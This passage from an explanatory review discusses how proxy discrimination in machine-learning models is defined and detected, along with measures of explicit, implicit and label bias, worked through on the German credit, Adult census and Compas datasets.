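A feature can also be a proxy for one attribute and not another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose program charges members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included people's genetic risk, so it is a proxy for that risk. If the model included race instead, membership would probably still predict claims. In that case the insurer would not be using it as a proxy for race, even though the higher price would disproportionately harm African Americans.

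Weerts and colleagues describe several causal paths that help distinguish the last two definitions. The table describes these paths in words and adds the second firm.

| What causes what | Example | Can the feature be a proxy for Kilbertus and colleagues? | Is it proxy discrimination for Prince and Schwarcz? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects both the feature and the outcome | A mutation causes Huntington's disease and leads people to join a patient support group | Yes | Yes |
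| The attribute affects the feature, and affects the outcome through something unrecorded | Women more often work part-time, and also drive more carefully and so make fewer insurance claims | Yes | Yes |
| The attribute affects the feature, which affects the outcome | Women more often take career breaks, and the second firm rejects more people who took them | Yes | No |
| A third factor affects the attribute, the feature and the outcome | Education influences religious belief, vocabulary and qualifications for a job | No | No |

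### Where the definitions run into trouble

Kilbertus's definition can count a model as using a feature even if the model gives it almost no weight. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that rates applicants for a programming job by their university subject and their years of programming experience. It gives the subject almost no weight, but computing students start programming at university, so the subject affects their experience. Suppose the model gives no weight at all to the subject and 10 points for each year of experience, and a computing degree adds three years. Changing only the subject on a CV would leave the rating the same, so Datta's measure of influence would be zero, but the rating would be 30 points higher if the person had actually studied computing instead of another subject.

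The model could cancel this effect by subtracting 30 points for a computing degree. It would then meet Kilbertus and colleagues' condition, but the degree subject would have a large weight of its own, which Datta's measure would detect. Leaving the subject out would not cancel the effect, because a computing degree would still raise the rating through experience. Kilbertus and colleagues show that leaving out a proxy is enough when it has no effect on the remaining features.

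All of this depends on having the right causal diagram, as *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out, and data alone often can't supply one. Requiring a proxy to be a causal descendant of the attribute can also exclude features that plainly work as proxies. Tschantz gives the example of an employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs, and so prefers people who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both low costs and willingness to gather carts, but low costs don't cause the willingness, so willingness isn't a descendant of the attribute the employer cares about.

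Applying Prince and Schwarcz's condition requires records of the protected attribute alongside the outcomes, but not a full diagram. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes how to apply it to a regression by fitting the model once without the attribute and once with it, then measuring how far the feature's coefficient moves. In the earlier example of part-time work, the coefficient would move from −2.75 to zero. One would expect a similar shift in an example from Prince (2020), *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, in which a car insurer uses whether someone shops at a men's clothing store. Shopping there has no obvious effect on driving, but it indicates sex, which predicts claims.

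The result can mislead when two features carry the same information. Tschantz describes two features that predict an outcome equally well. Ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients, gives either feature a coefficient of 1 when used alone and gives each 0.5 when both are included. An auditor could start with either feature and conclude that it was a proxy for the other. Deciding which one is the proxy takes knowledge of the subject.

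Prince and Schwarcz's definition is the most useful of the three for finding out whether a model has inherited a penalty from its labels, because only it distinguishes the two firms. An auditor who has a finished model and a sample of applicants, but no record of past outcomes, can't apply it and would do better with Datta's. Tschantz doesn't choose among the definitions and concludes that "proxy discrimination" covers a cluster of related concerns, and that the term becomes more fitting as more of the conditions hold and the stakes rise.

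### Searching a trained model

Datta and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for proxy use. It divides a model into its component expressions, calculates the association and influence of each, and reports those that exceed both thresholds. It needs full access to the model and a dataset that includes the protected attribute.

They look inside the model because they proved that no definition of proxy use based only on how a model's outputs depend on its inputs can meet four reasonable conditions at once. Direct use of race must always count. Replacing an input with something that perfectly predicts it must not make proxy use disappear. An input the model ignores must make no difference, and a model whose inputs are unrelated to race must not count as using it. These conditions conflict because a proxy's effect can cancel out when the model's steps are combined into one function. Their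 definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so two programs with identical outputs can get different results. They acknowledge that a developer who wanted to hide proxy use could defeat the method.

They tested it on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions. They removed sex from the Adult census data and trained a tree to predict income, as a bank might. The tree's first question was about relationship status, which was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the predictions. But the possible values for relationship status include "husband" and "wife", so anyone who read the list would have found the same problem.

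The other results are less obvious and weaker. The researchers analysed a rule for promoting firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, using the exam results of 118 people. The complete rule had an association of 0.044 with race. Its separate parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060, so examining them revealed slightly more than the final decisions did. In records of 125 Japanese credit applicants, a decision tree trained without sex as an input had an overall association with sex of only 0.005. Its first question, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020, but a lender could probably justify asking it.

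The program can miss a proxy made up of many weak pieces in different parts of a model. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solve this problem for linear regression, where the prediction is a sum of weighted features:

ŷ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

They define a component of the model as

P = α₁β₁x₁ + α₂β₂x₂ + … + αₙβₙxₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

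A component can therefore include all of one term, half of another and none of a third. A component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the prediction, Var(P) / Var(ŷ). For career breaks and sex, the association is 0.36, the same R-squared that determined how much of the label bias reached the predictions.

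There are infinitely many components, so a program can't check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues instead set a minimum association and search for the component with the most influence. They treat each variable as an arrow whose squared length is its variance, and the angle between two arrows represents the correlation between the variables. Components closely associated with race lie inside a cone around the arrow for race, and the program looks for the longest arrow in that cone. The exact problem is hard to solve reliably. An easier version overestimates influence, so it can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the thresholds.

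Yeom and colleagues first applied this to Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as perpetrator or victim. The list's creator said it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination. The researchers didn't have the model, so they trained a regression on the same eight inputs, and it explained about 80 percent of the variation in the list's scores. They then searched for proxies using the records of 290,085 Black and white people.

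| Minimum association with race | Greatest influence found |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |

These are weak proxies, though squaring a correlation can make it look weaker than it is. An association of 0.05 is a correlation of 0.22, which for two groups of equal size corresponds to a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. With both at 0.05, the regression has no proxy for race. That is fairly good evidence about how the inputs affected the scores, but it can't show whether the police records behind those inputs were accurate.

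Their method also lets an auditor exempt one feature whose use seems justified. They exempted gang membership, which was more closely associated with race than any other input and is a plausible cause of involvement in violence. Every remaining component then had an association below 0.033. The exemption is a judgement about what is legitimate, like the choice of a job licence in the earlier example. If police had been quicker to record Black people as gang members, exempting gang membership would hide that bias in the data.

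The second test used 1990s data on 1,994 American communities. The researchers removed the variables that directly measured race, then trained a regression to predict violent crime from the remaining 90. They measured race as the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The single feature most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73. A component that combined 58 features had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, so removing or exempting any one feature would achieve little.

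Yeom and colleagues also report that the model amplified the bias in the data, because the association with race rose from 0.48 for actual crime rates to 0.65 for predicted ones. The increase may arise partly because a regression's predictions leave out the variation it can't explain. The predictions can therefore correlate more closely with race even if the average difference between communities hasn't grown.

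### Testing a single decision

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic to examine one decision at a time. They look for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the model's decision, whatever the person's other characteristics. Then they check whether those facts could apply to only one sex, given what is known about real applicants.

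Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a small neural network classes as a good credit risk. They trained the network on a simplified version of the German credit data with ten yes-or-no facts per applicant. The explanation for his result lists his age, savings, loan duration, marital status and reason for borrowing, but not his sex. However, he is single and wants to buy a car, and no woman in the data fits both descriptions. The explanation therefore applies only to men, so they class the decision as biased by proxy.

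Their work also exposes a weakness in the test that reporters used on Rotterdam's welfare model, which changed only the recorded sex. Changing only Yahya's sex creates a single woman who wants a car loan, which the background rule makes impossible. Sonna and Grastien prove that, where the background knowledge allows a proxy, two models can make the same decision for every real applicant while one passes this kind of test and the other fails it, because their decisions differ only for people who cannot exist under that background knowledge.

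The method depends heavily on the rule, however, and the rule describes this dataset rather than women in general. Adding one woman who is single and has a car loan would overturn it, and the method can't use a pattern that holds for only 99 percent of applicants. Sonna and Grastien also conclude that Yahya's decision is fair, because a woman who isn't single but has the same age group, savings and loan duration gets the same result. So far the method is only a proof of concept.

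### What makes proxy use wrong

Finding that a model uses a proxy doesn't settle whether that use is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that decision to a person. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, law professor Hellman (2025) asks how the person should decide, and argues that people use "proxy" in several reasonable ways and that no fact about the word can show which is correct.

She sorts the existing accounts into statistical, historical and intentional ones, and for each gives a case it seems to miss. She says Prince and Schwarcz's account, her example of a statistical one, would not treat postcode as a proxy for race in lending, because postcode also reflects wealth and income and would still predict repayment after controlling for race. But Prince and Schwarcz require only that some of a feature's usefulness come from race, so postcode could still qualify. Her objection works against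 an account that requires all of the feature's predictive power to come from race.

On the historical account, which the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson defends, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. That covers postcodes but probably not membership of a support group for a genetic disease, which people might well join even in a perfectly just society. The intentional account comes from a 1979 US Supreme Court case about a Massachusetts policy that favoured veterans for state jobs when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The Court asked whether the legislature had chosen the policy because it would disadvantage women. By that standard, machine-learning models would almost never use proxies, because people rarely tell them to.

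Hellman instead asks when we should treat using a feature as if it were using the protected attribute itself. When we should, the practice needs a much stronger justification, though it isn't automatically wrong. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why certain attributes deserve protection.

On the first point, she holds that a person discriminates by race if race causes them to treat someone differently, even if they don't realise it. Her example is an employer who consciously rejects racial bias but unconsciously underrates a Black candidate. If only conscious reasons counted, the employer would not be discriminating. On the second, she argues that distinctions by race or sex are especially likely to demean people, because of what such treatment expresses. A feature should therefore count as a proxy if the attribute helps cause the decision and using the feature expresses much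 the same thing as using the attribute.

On Hellman's account, a program that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, is clearly using sex, because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Postcodes in lending are a less clear case, but because the public remembers redlining, using them carries some of the same meaning as excluding people by race. Hellman would not say that a university uses race when it favours applicants whose parents didn't attend college in order to admit more Black and Latino students, because that preference is much less likely to demean anyone.

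The strongest opposing view is that outcomes matter more than meaning. Twenty weak features in the earlier example restored 88 percent of a penalty on women, and a combination like that has no public meaning. It is hard to see how using it could demean anyone, yet the women lose almost as much as if the model used sex directly. Tschantz reports that Prince and Schwarcz argue that a law banning the use of a trait that really is predictive is meant to prevent certain outcomes for the protected group, and how those outcomes arise is secondary.

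Hellman can reply that a harmful practice still needs some justification even if it doesn't use a proxy in her sense. US law already requires a justification for practices with a disparate impact, although one that is easier to provide. But several legal scholars whom Tschantz cites think that almost any accurate model would meet that requirement. If they are right, Hellman's account offers little protection against the obscure combinations that machine learning is best at finding, and there is a stronger case for judging those combinations by their outcomes.

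Judging proxy discrimination by its meaning can also reward ignorance. Tschantz describes an argument by the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, who hesitate to condemn accurate proxy discrimination that nobody has noticed, because it is too hidden to reinforce hostile attitudes. They admit that somebody will eventually notice it. Westreich and Grimmelmann warn that if liability depended on what employers know about their models, employers would have a reason not to examine them.

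## How are explicit and implicit bias measured in one dataset?

The simplest measures of explicit bias compare how often two groups received the favourable outcome. The statistical parity difference is one group's rate minus the other's, and the disparate impact ratio is one rate divided by the other, so equal rates give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. In the German credit records, according to figures from Ceccon and colleagues, 57.9 percent of applicants aged 25 or under have the label "good credit", compared with 72.8 percent of older applicants. The difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79.

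The difference and the ratio can give different answers about which dataset has the larger gap. In the Compas records, 47.7 percent of Black defendants and 60.9 percent of white defendants did not reoffend, a difference of 13 points and a ratio of 0.78. The credit records therefore have the larger gap by the difference, but Compas has the larger gap by the ratio. If we count the unfavourable outcomes instead, the credit records have the larger gap by the ratio too. Younger applicants were 1.55 times as likely as older ones to have the label "bad credit", while Black defendants were 1.34 times as likely as white ones to have a recorded reoffence. The size of the difference is the same whichever outcome we count.

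Chance can also affect the gap measured in a small dataset. The credit records include only about 190 applicants aged 25 or under, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 7 to 23 points. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) combined such comparisons with tests of statistical significance.

### Comparing people who are alike

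An overall gap can point in the opposite direction from the gap among similar people. Suppose a firm hires for two jobs, and most women apply for the one that is harder to get:

| Job | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Clerk | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Both jobs | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Overall, men are ahead by 20 points. Within each job, women are ahead by 10 points.

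The overall gap shows that fewer women than men got a job, but not that the people choosing among the applicants favoured men, and the rates within each job suggest that they didn't. However, if the firm's recruiters had steered women towards the analyst job, comparing applicants within each job would miss that discrimination. This comparison also assumes that the men and women who applied for each job were equally well qualified, which can't be checked from the table.

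Adding more features makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer people to compare. Ten yes-or-no features can divide people into 1,024 groups, and the German credit dataset has only 1,000 applicants. An auditor can then search for the groups with the largest gaps, or compare people who are similar instead of identical.

### Searching for discriminatory rules

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, took the first approach. They used classification rules, which have the form "if an applicant has these characteristics, the bank refuses the loan". A rule's confidence is the share of people meeting its conditions who have the stated outcome. Extended lift is how many times larger the confidence becomes when the rule also mentions a protected group:

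extended lift = P(refused | group, context) / P(refused | context)

The context can be any set of other characteristics, such as living in a certain town and wanting a car loan.

Suppose all 1,000 households in the earlier town, 200 of them Black, asked the same bank for a loan, and the bank refused 120 Black households and 120 white ones. The rule "lives in this town, so refused" has a confidence of 24 percent. Adding "Black" to the rule raises its confidence to 60 percent, so the extended lift is 2.5. In the method's terms, this is direct discrimination because the rule names the protected group.

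The bank refused 15 percent of white households, so a direct comparison of the two groups gives a ratio of 4. Extended lift is lower because it compares Black households with all households, including the Black ones. Its maximum therefore depends on the size of the group. If half the applicants were women and the bank refused only women, the extended lift would be 2. A single threshold is therefore harder to reach for a large group than for a small one.

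With rules, a program can check many contexts and find a gap that exists only among, say, older women who want to buy furniture. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) developed the method further in *Data mining for discrimination discovery*. But a search through thousands of small contexts will also turn up large gaps by chance. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, point out that time and cost usually limit an inspection to the top-ranked rules, so the choice between measuring gaps as differences or ratios can determine which cases anyone looks at.

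The method can also expose indirect discrimination when the records don't include race. In the earlier town, 160 of the 200 Black households lived in one district, along with 90 white ones. Suppose the bank's records show only the district, and the bank refused 180 of the 250 households there. The rule "lives in this district, so refused" doesn't include race, but an auditor with census figures knows that only 90 households in the district are white, so at least 90 of the 180 refused households must be Black. The bank therefore refused at least 45 percent of the town's Black households, and the extended lift is at least 0.45 / 0.24, or about 1.9.

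The same calculation in terms of confidences is

P(refused | Black) ≥ P(district | Black) × [P(refused | district) − P(white | district)] / P(Black | district)

which gives 0.8 × (0.72 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.45. The census figures are what Pedreschi and colleagues call background knowledge, and their paper includes a formal result that uses such knowledge to connect apparently safe rules with discriminatory ones. The true figure in this example was 60 percent, so the auditor gets a cautious estimate without seeing anyone's race.

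The estimate depends on segregation. If every district were 20 percent Black, 200 of the 250 households in this one would be white. All 180 refusals could then have gone to white households, so the census couldn't show whether any Black households were refused. Even in the segregated town, the calculation doesn't show that the bank treated Black and white neighbours differently. The bank may have refused both at the same rate because of where they lived, as in redlining.

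### The fuzzy-rough measure of explicit bias

Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri compare people who are similar instead of identical. Their measure, fuzzy-rough uncertainty, is based on the boundary between two classes, such as good and bad credit. A person is in the boundary if someone similar has the other label. "Fuzzy" means that a person can be in the boundary to any degree from 0 to 1.

The calculation starts with the distance between each pair of applicants. Every category on which the two differ, such as sex or type of housing, adds 1. Numbers such as age are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the gap between the two applicants' values is added. The distance is then turned into a similarity:

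similarity = e^(−λ × distance)

where λ is 0.5 in the main experiment. Identical applicants have a similarity of 1. The full definition of the boundary uses several operations from fuzzy logic, but with the recommended settings it comes down to something simple: people's membership of the boundary of their own class equals their similarity to the most similar person with the other label.

The program then removes a protected feature, recalculates everyone's membership, and records the increases. The score for the feature is

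score = √(sum of squared increases) / √(sum of squared original memberships)

averaged over the classes. Suppose a dataset contains only a man with good credit and a woman with bad credit who are otherwise identical. Their distance is 1, so each has a boundary membership of 0.61. Without sex they are indistinguishable and the membership rises to 1, which gives sex a score of 0.65. If they had differed only in housing, removing sex would have changed nothing and the score would be 0.

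In the German credit records, sex scored 0.224 and age scored 0.107. The status of the applicant's checking account scored highest of any feature, at 0.39. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri conclude that the records contain more explicit bias related to sex than to age.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the score measures how much a feature helps to separate the two classes. The checking account has the highest score because it helps to separate good borrowers from bad ones, which isn't considered bias. A protected feature could score high for the same reason. The calculation also assumes that every label is correct. A high score doesn't show which sex is worse off either, since swapping the labels of the man and woman above would leave the score at 0.65.

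The distance formula may also account for the difference between the scores for sex and age. A man and a woman always differ by 1 on sex, whereas two applicants 15 years apart would differ by only about 0.27 on age if the ages in the dataset spanned 56 years. Other numerical features also score low. The amount of credit has the lowest score of all 20 features, although Grau and colleagues later found it among the four most important features for a model trained on the same records.

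The measure can also miss an obvious bias. In the first firm's hiring record, every applicant has an exact match with the opposite result. For example, the firm hired some women without a career break and rejected others. Everyone's boundary membership is already 1, so removing sex can't raise it, and sex scores 0 despite the 30-point gap between men and women. Exact matches are rarer in a dataset with 20 features, but the score still depends on each person's closest counterpart, not on how often a group succeeds.

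Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri tested other settings and found more bias for sex than for age throughout, but the size of the scores varied greatly. Two of the four versions of one fuzzy operation showed no change for any feature, and a different distance formula reduced the changes to between 0 and 0.03. They recommend the settings that produce the largest changes, but larger changes are a weak reason to prefer a setting. They also advise comparing each score with that of a reference feature. The score for sex is 56 percent of the score for checking account, and the score for age is 28 percent. The method is slow and hard to use with more than about 30,000 records.

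They also compared their measure with two existing individual-level measures. One of these, consistency, measures whether similar people get similar results. It was 0.746 with all features, 0.746 without age and 0.743 without sex. They take these tiny changes as a sign that the existing measures failed to detect the bias, but this assumes there was a bias to detect. *Quantifying Group Fairness with Fuzzy-Rough Sets in Pattern Classification Problems* (Koutsoviti-Koumeri, Napoles Ruiz and Vanhoof, 2026) has since reformulated the fuzzy-rough measure to assess group fairness.

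### The fuzzy cognitive map for implicit bias

To detect implicit bias, the 2021 paper combines the fuzzy-rough score with the strongest correlation between the protected feature and any unprotected one. When that correlation is strong, a low score suggests implicit bias, and a high score may mean both explicit and implicit bias. The paper calls a low score with a weak correlation the "safe scenario". Experts must decide what counts as strong. Even then, "safe" is too reassuring, as the earlier example with 20 weak features showed.

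Nápoles and colleagues tried to account for all the correlations at once with a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a network in which each feature is a node and the strength of each link is the correlation between two features, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. The user activates some unprotected features by giving them a starting value between 0 and 1, and sets the rest to 0. Activation then spreads along the links in repeated steps:

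A(t+1) = φ × A(t)W / ‖A(t)W‖ + (1 − φ) × A(0)

A(t) is the list of activations at step t, W is the table of correlations, and dividing by the length ‖A(t)W‖ keeps the numbers from growing. φ determines how much the result depends on the correlations rather than the starting values. The final activation of a protected feature is its implicit bias score.

In the hiring record, for example, career breaks and sex have a correlation of 0.6, and each feature has a correlation of 1 with itself. The calculation starts with 1 for career breaks and 0 for sex. Multiplying by the correlations gives 1 and 0.6, and dividing both by 1.17, the length of the vector (1, 0.6), gives 0.86 and 0.51. If φ is 0.6, sex has an activation of 0.6 × 0.51, or 0.31, after the first step.

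Nápoles and colleagues show that when φ is 1 and the table of correlations meets certain conditions, the activations settle on one fixed pattern determined by the correlations, whatever their starting values. That pattern reflects how well connected each feature is compared with the others, which can be misleading. For example, in a network with only career breaks and sex, both would end at 0.71 whether their correlation was 0.6 or 0.06.

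For the German credit records, the researchers ran three sets of simulations. In each, they activated features that correlate with one protected attribute: age, sex or being a foreign worker. With φ at 1, sex had the highest activation in all three, at about 0.22, even when they had activated the features most closely related to age, such as how long applicants had been in their job and at their address.

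The network doesn't use the labels. Nápoles and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the labels may be biased. But without labels, the score can't measure bias in decisions. Like the largest correlation, the score is at best a rough guide to proxy capacity.

Activation also doesn't show the direction of any bias. When the researchers replaced age, sex and foreign-worker status with separate nodes for groups, the youngest applicants had the highest activation, and single men were also near the top. The researchers describe single men as one of the groups facing the most discrimination, but a high activation shows only that being a single man correlates with other features, which could just as well be an advantage.

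Nápoles and colleagues also suggest using φ to make decisions fairer. In the first set of simulations, reducing φ from 1 to 0.6 halved the activation for sex, from 0.22 to 0.11, and they infer that a decision-maker could rely on up to 60 percent of the correlation patterns in the data. But lowering φ changes only how the score is calculated, not the loan records or anything a model might learn from them.

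### Why the ranking of sex and age changed

A follow-up by Grau and colleagues used nearly the same network on the same records and found more implicit bias for age than for sex. One change was how they measured the link between a number and a category. The 2022 paper used R-squared, a squared correlation, which makes weak links look even weaker. This affected age much more than sex, because age is a number and most of the other features are categories. Grau and colleagues instead had a program sort ages into groups and then used Cramér's V, the measure already in use for pairs of categories. The link between age and length of employment rose from 0.17 to 0.37, and the link between age and housing from 0.09 to 0.21. The corresponding links for sex stayed at 0.22 and 0.23.

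The measures in these papers disagree about the German credit records as follows:

| Measure | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in favourable rates | −0.135 | −0.202 |
| Ratio of favourable rates | 0.834 | 0.752 |
| Fuzzy-rough score | 0.224 | 0.107 |
| Strongest correlation with an unprotected feature | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Fuzzy cognitive map, 2022 | Higher | Lower |
| Fuzzy cognitive map, 2023 | Lower | Higher |

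The first two rows compare women with men and applicants under 25 with older ones. They imply more favourable outcomes than the labels contain, so they probably describe a model's predictions. That would explain why the age gap is 20 points here and 15 in the labels. Some disagreement among the measures is reasonable, since they assess different things, but disagreement between the last two rows is harder to justify because they are meant to measure the same thing. Grau and colleagues warn that a malicious decision-maker could choose whichever method makes a biased decision look acceptable.

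The follow-up also changed the starting values. It used SHAP, which divides a model's prediction for one person among the features, and activated each feature according to its share. For one low earner in the Adult census data, sex was among the least important features by SHAP but had the second-highest activation in the network. The correlation between sex and relationship status was 0.65.

This is a useful warning against concluding that a model is unbiased just because it gives little weight to sex, but it's weaker evidence that the model was biased. No link in the network is negative, so a protected feature that starts at 0 can only rise, and it will rise if it has any correlation with an active feature. The simulations also followed only two randomly chosen people from each dataset.

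### Looking for wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure called Separation Difference, which looks for label bias without any outside data. It starts with a model trained to predict the labels and checks how well the model ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones. If men are the advantaged group, the measure has two parts:

within groups = AUC among men − AUC among women

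across groups = P(positive man ranks above negative woman) − P(positive woman ranks above negative man)

Separation Difference is the average of two differences, one between the AUCs within each group and one between the two probabilities across groups. If the AUC is 0.85 among men and 0.75 among women, the first difference is 0.10. If the probabilities across groups are 0.90 and 0.60, the second is 0.30, and the Separation Difference is 0.20.

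The reasoning is that wrong labels make a group harder to rank. Suppose 50 of 100 women deserve a positive label, and a model ranks a deserving woman above an undeserving one 85 percent of the time. Assessors wrongly give a negative label to 10 of the deserving women, chosen at random. Those 10 look like the other deserving women, so the model ranks a woman with a positive label above one of them only half the time. They make up a sixth of the 60 women with negative labels, so the AUC among women falls from 0.85 to 0.79 (5/6 × 0.85 + 1/6 × 0.5).

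When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels in their datasets, Separation Difference rose with the share of wrong labels in almost every case, though the rise was barely noticeable on Compas. The measure stayed fairly stable when they strengthened the proxies, which suggests that it responds to label errors in particular. They offer no threshold for a worrying value and recommend the measure only for comparing datasets.

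The test used random errors, which are the easiest kind for it to detect. Suppose the assessors had instead given a negative label to every woman who had taken a career break. Because this prejudice is more predictable than random errors, a model that receives the career-break column could learn it and predict the women's labels very well. The first part of the measure might then show no problem or even favour women.

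The measure can also be high when the labels are correct. Ceccon and colleagues interpret it as showing considerable label bias against unmarried people in Adult, where 45 percent of married people and 7 percent of unmarried people have the high-income label. But there is no obvious reason why the census would understate unmarried people's incomes. More likely, the two groups' incomes differed. A model that can distinguish married from unmarried people will then rank many low-earning married people above high-earning unmarried ones, which raises the second part of the measure.

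No measure calculated from a dataset alone, however refined, can distinguish a real difference between groups from one created by wrong labels. Two lenders could have identical records, in which 20 percent of men and 30 percent of women are labeled "defaulted". At the first, those are the true rates. At the second, men and women defaulted equally often, but clerks recorded some of the women's late payments as defaults. Because the records are identical, any measure calculated from them gives the same result for both lenders.

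To tell the lenders apart, an auditor needs evidence from outside the records, such as bank statements for a random sample of borrowers. Obermeyer and colleagues had that kind of evidence in patients' signs of uncontrolled illness. Without it, an auditor can only assume whether a gap comes from biased labels or from a real difference between the groups.

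## How are proxies found among the features of a dataset?

An auditor looks for proxies in a dataset by testing how well its features predict the protected attribute. The tests don't use the labels, so they need no outside evidence about what people deserved, as a search for wrong labels would. They do need a record of each person's protected attribute, which many companies lack. The tests measure proxy capacity, so a feature that strongly predicts sex may still have no influence on a trained model.

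### One feature at a time

The simplest check is a table of correlations. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a company correlate every feature with every protected attribute before it trains a model. The paper uses Kendall's tau, which depends only on how two columns rank people and so works for features on different scales. If a correlation exceeds about 0.5, the paper advises treating the feature with caution, or as if it were a protected attribute. Career breaks and sex have a correlation of 0.6 in the earlier hiring record, so this advice would apply to career breaks.

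Ranking makes no sense for features like occupation or country of birth, whose categories have no order. For these, auditors can use Cramér's V, which compares the number of people in each cell of a table with the number one would expect if the two columns were unrelated:

V = √[ χ² / (n × (k − 1)) ]

Here n is the number of people, k is the number of categories in whichever column has fewer, and χ² is the sum over all cells of (actual − expected)² / expected. If sex and career break were unrelated, the hiring record would be expected to have 50 people in each of the four combinations, but the actual counts are 80, 20, 20 and 80. Each cell adds 30² / 50 = 18, so χ² is 72 and V is √(72 / 200) = 0.6. For two yes-or-no columns, V equals the absolute value of the correlation.

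Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute:

mutual information = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

where Z is the attribute, X is the feature and H is entropy, as before. With equal numbers of men and women, sex starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing about career breaks leaves 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The maximum depends on the size of the group, which makes it hard to set one cutoff for every attribute. Membership of a group that makes up 3 percent of the data has only 0.19 bits of uncertainty to begin with, so even a perfect proxy for it would score lower than career breaks do for sex.

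A dataset can pass all of these checks and still reveal the attribute. Suppose it has 100 yes-or-no features, each true of 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men, and unrelated to one another within each sex. Each feature has a correlation with sex of only 0.10. But the average woman has 55 "yes" answers and the average man has 45, so counting the "yes" answers predicts sex with an AUC of about 0.92.

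### All the features together

To catch such combinations, an auditor can train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the features, then test it on people who weren't in its training data. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, score the predictions by their balanced error rate. For sex, this is

BER = [ P(guess "man" | woman) + P(guess "woman" | man) ] / 2

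The balanced error rate is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guesses that contain no information. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when one group is much larger. If 90 percent of the people in a dataset are white, a program that always guesses "white" is right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced error rate is 0.5.

This test can find proxies that measures of single columns miss. In the earlier example of a firm with two sites and two shifts, only the combination of site and shift revealed sex. The correlation, Cramér's V and mutual information between sex and either column alone are all zero, but a classifier that treats each combination separately predicts sex with a balanced error rate of 0.2.

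Ceccon and colleagues run the same kind of test but score it with sAUC. When they tested sAUC on an artificial proxy, it rose as the proxy grew stronger. It stayed roughly the same when they flipped labels or removed members of the disadvantaged group, but became unstable when they removed almost the whole group.

Feldman and colleagues chose the balanced error rate because it has a direct connection to disparate impact. They define disparate impact by the 80 percent rule, a US guideline under which one group's selection rate should be more than 80 percent of the other's. The connection comes from treating a hiring decision as a guess about sex. Suppose someone guesses "man" for everyone the firm selects and "woman" for everyone it rejects. The guess is wrong for the women it selects and the men it rejects, so

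BER = (1 + women's selection rate − men's selection rate) / 2

A decision that selects men and women at very different rates is a good predictor of sex. If the best possible prediction of sex from the features has a balanced error rate of 0.47, no rule based on those features can select men and women at rates more than 6 percentage points apart, because 1 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.06.

Whether a gap of 6 points breaks the 80 percent rule depends on how many people the firm selects. Rates of 40 percent for women and 46 percent for men have a ratio of 0.87, which passes. Rates of 20 and 26 percent have a ratio of 0.77, which doesn't. Feldman and colleagues express this as a threshold. If a rule selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and has disparate impact, someone can predict the attribute from the features with a balanced error rate of at most

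1/2 − β/8

A dataset whose best balanced error rate is 0.47 is safe when β is 0.4, because the threshold is then 0.45, but not when β is 0.2, because the threshold rises to 0.475.

The guarantee becomes useless as β approaches zero. A firm that hires 2 percent of men and no women has the worst possible ratio, but its decisions predict sex with a balanced error rate of 0.49, barely better than chance. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a classifier can have a balanced error rate as close to 0.5 as one likes and still have a disparate impact of any severity. A certificate from this test should therefore state the lowest selection rate for which it holds.

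Feldman and colleagues tested the method on the German credit records, the Adult census data and the exam results of the New Haven firefighters. They made versions of each dataset that revealed less and less about the protected attribute, then trained three kinds of model on them. Nearly all the versions that passed the test produced models that satisfied the 80 percent rule, and the few exceptions narrowly missed it. But the researchers had first removed every feature with unordered categories, including relationship status, the feature in Adult that comes closest to revealing a person's sex.

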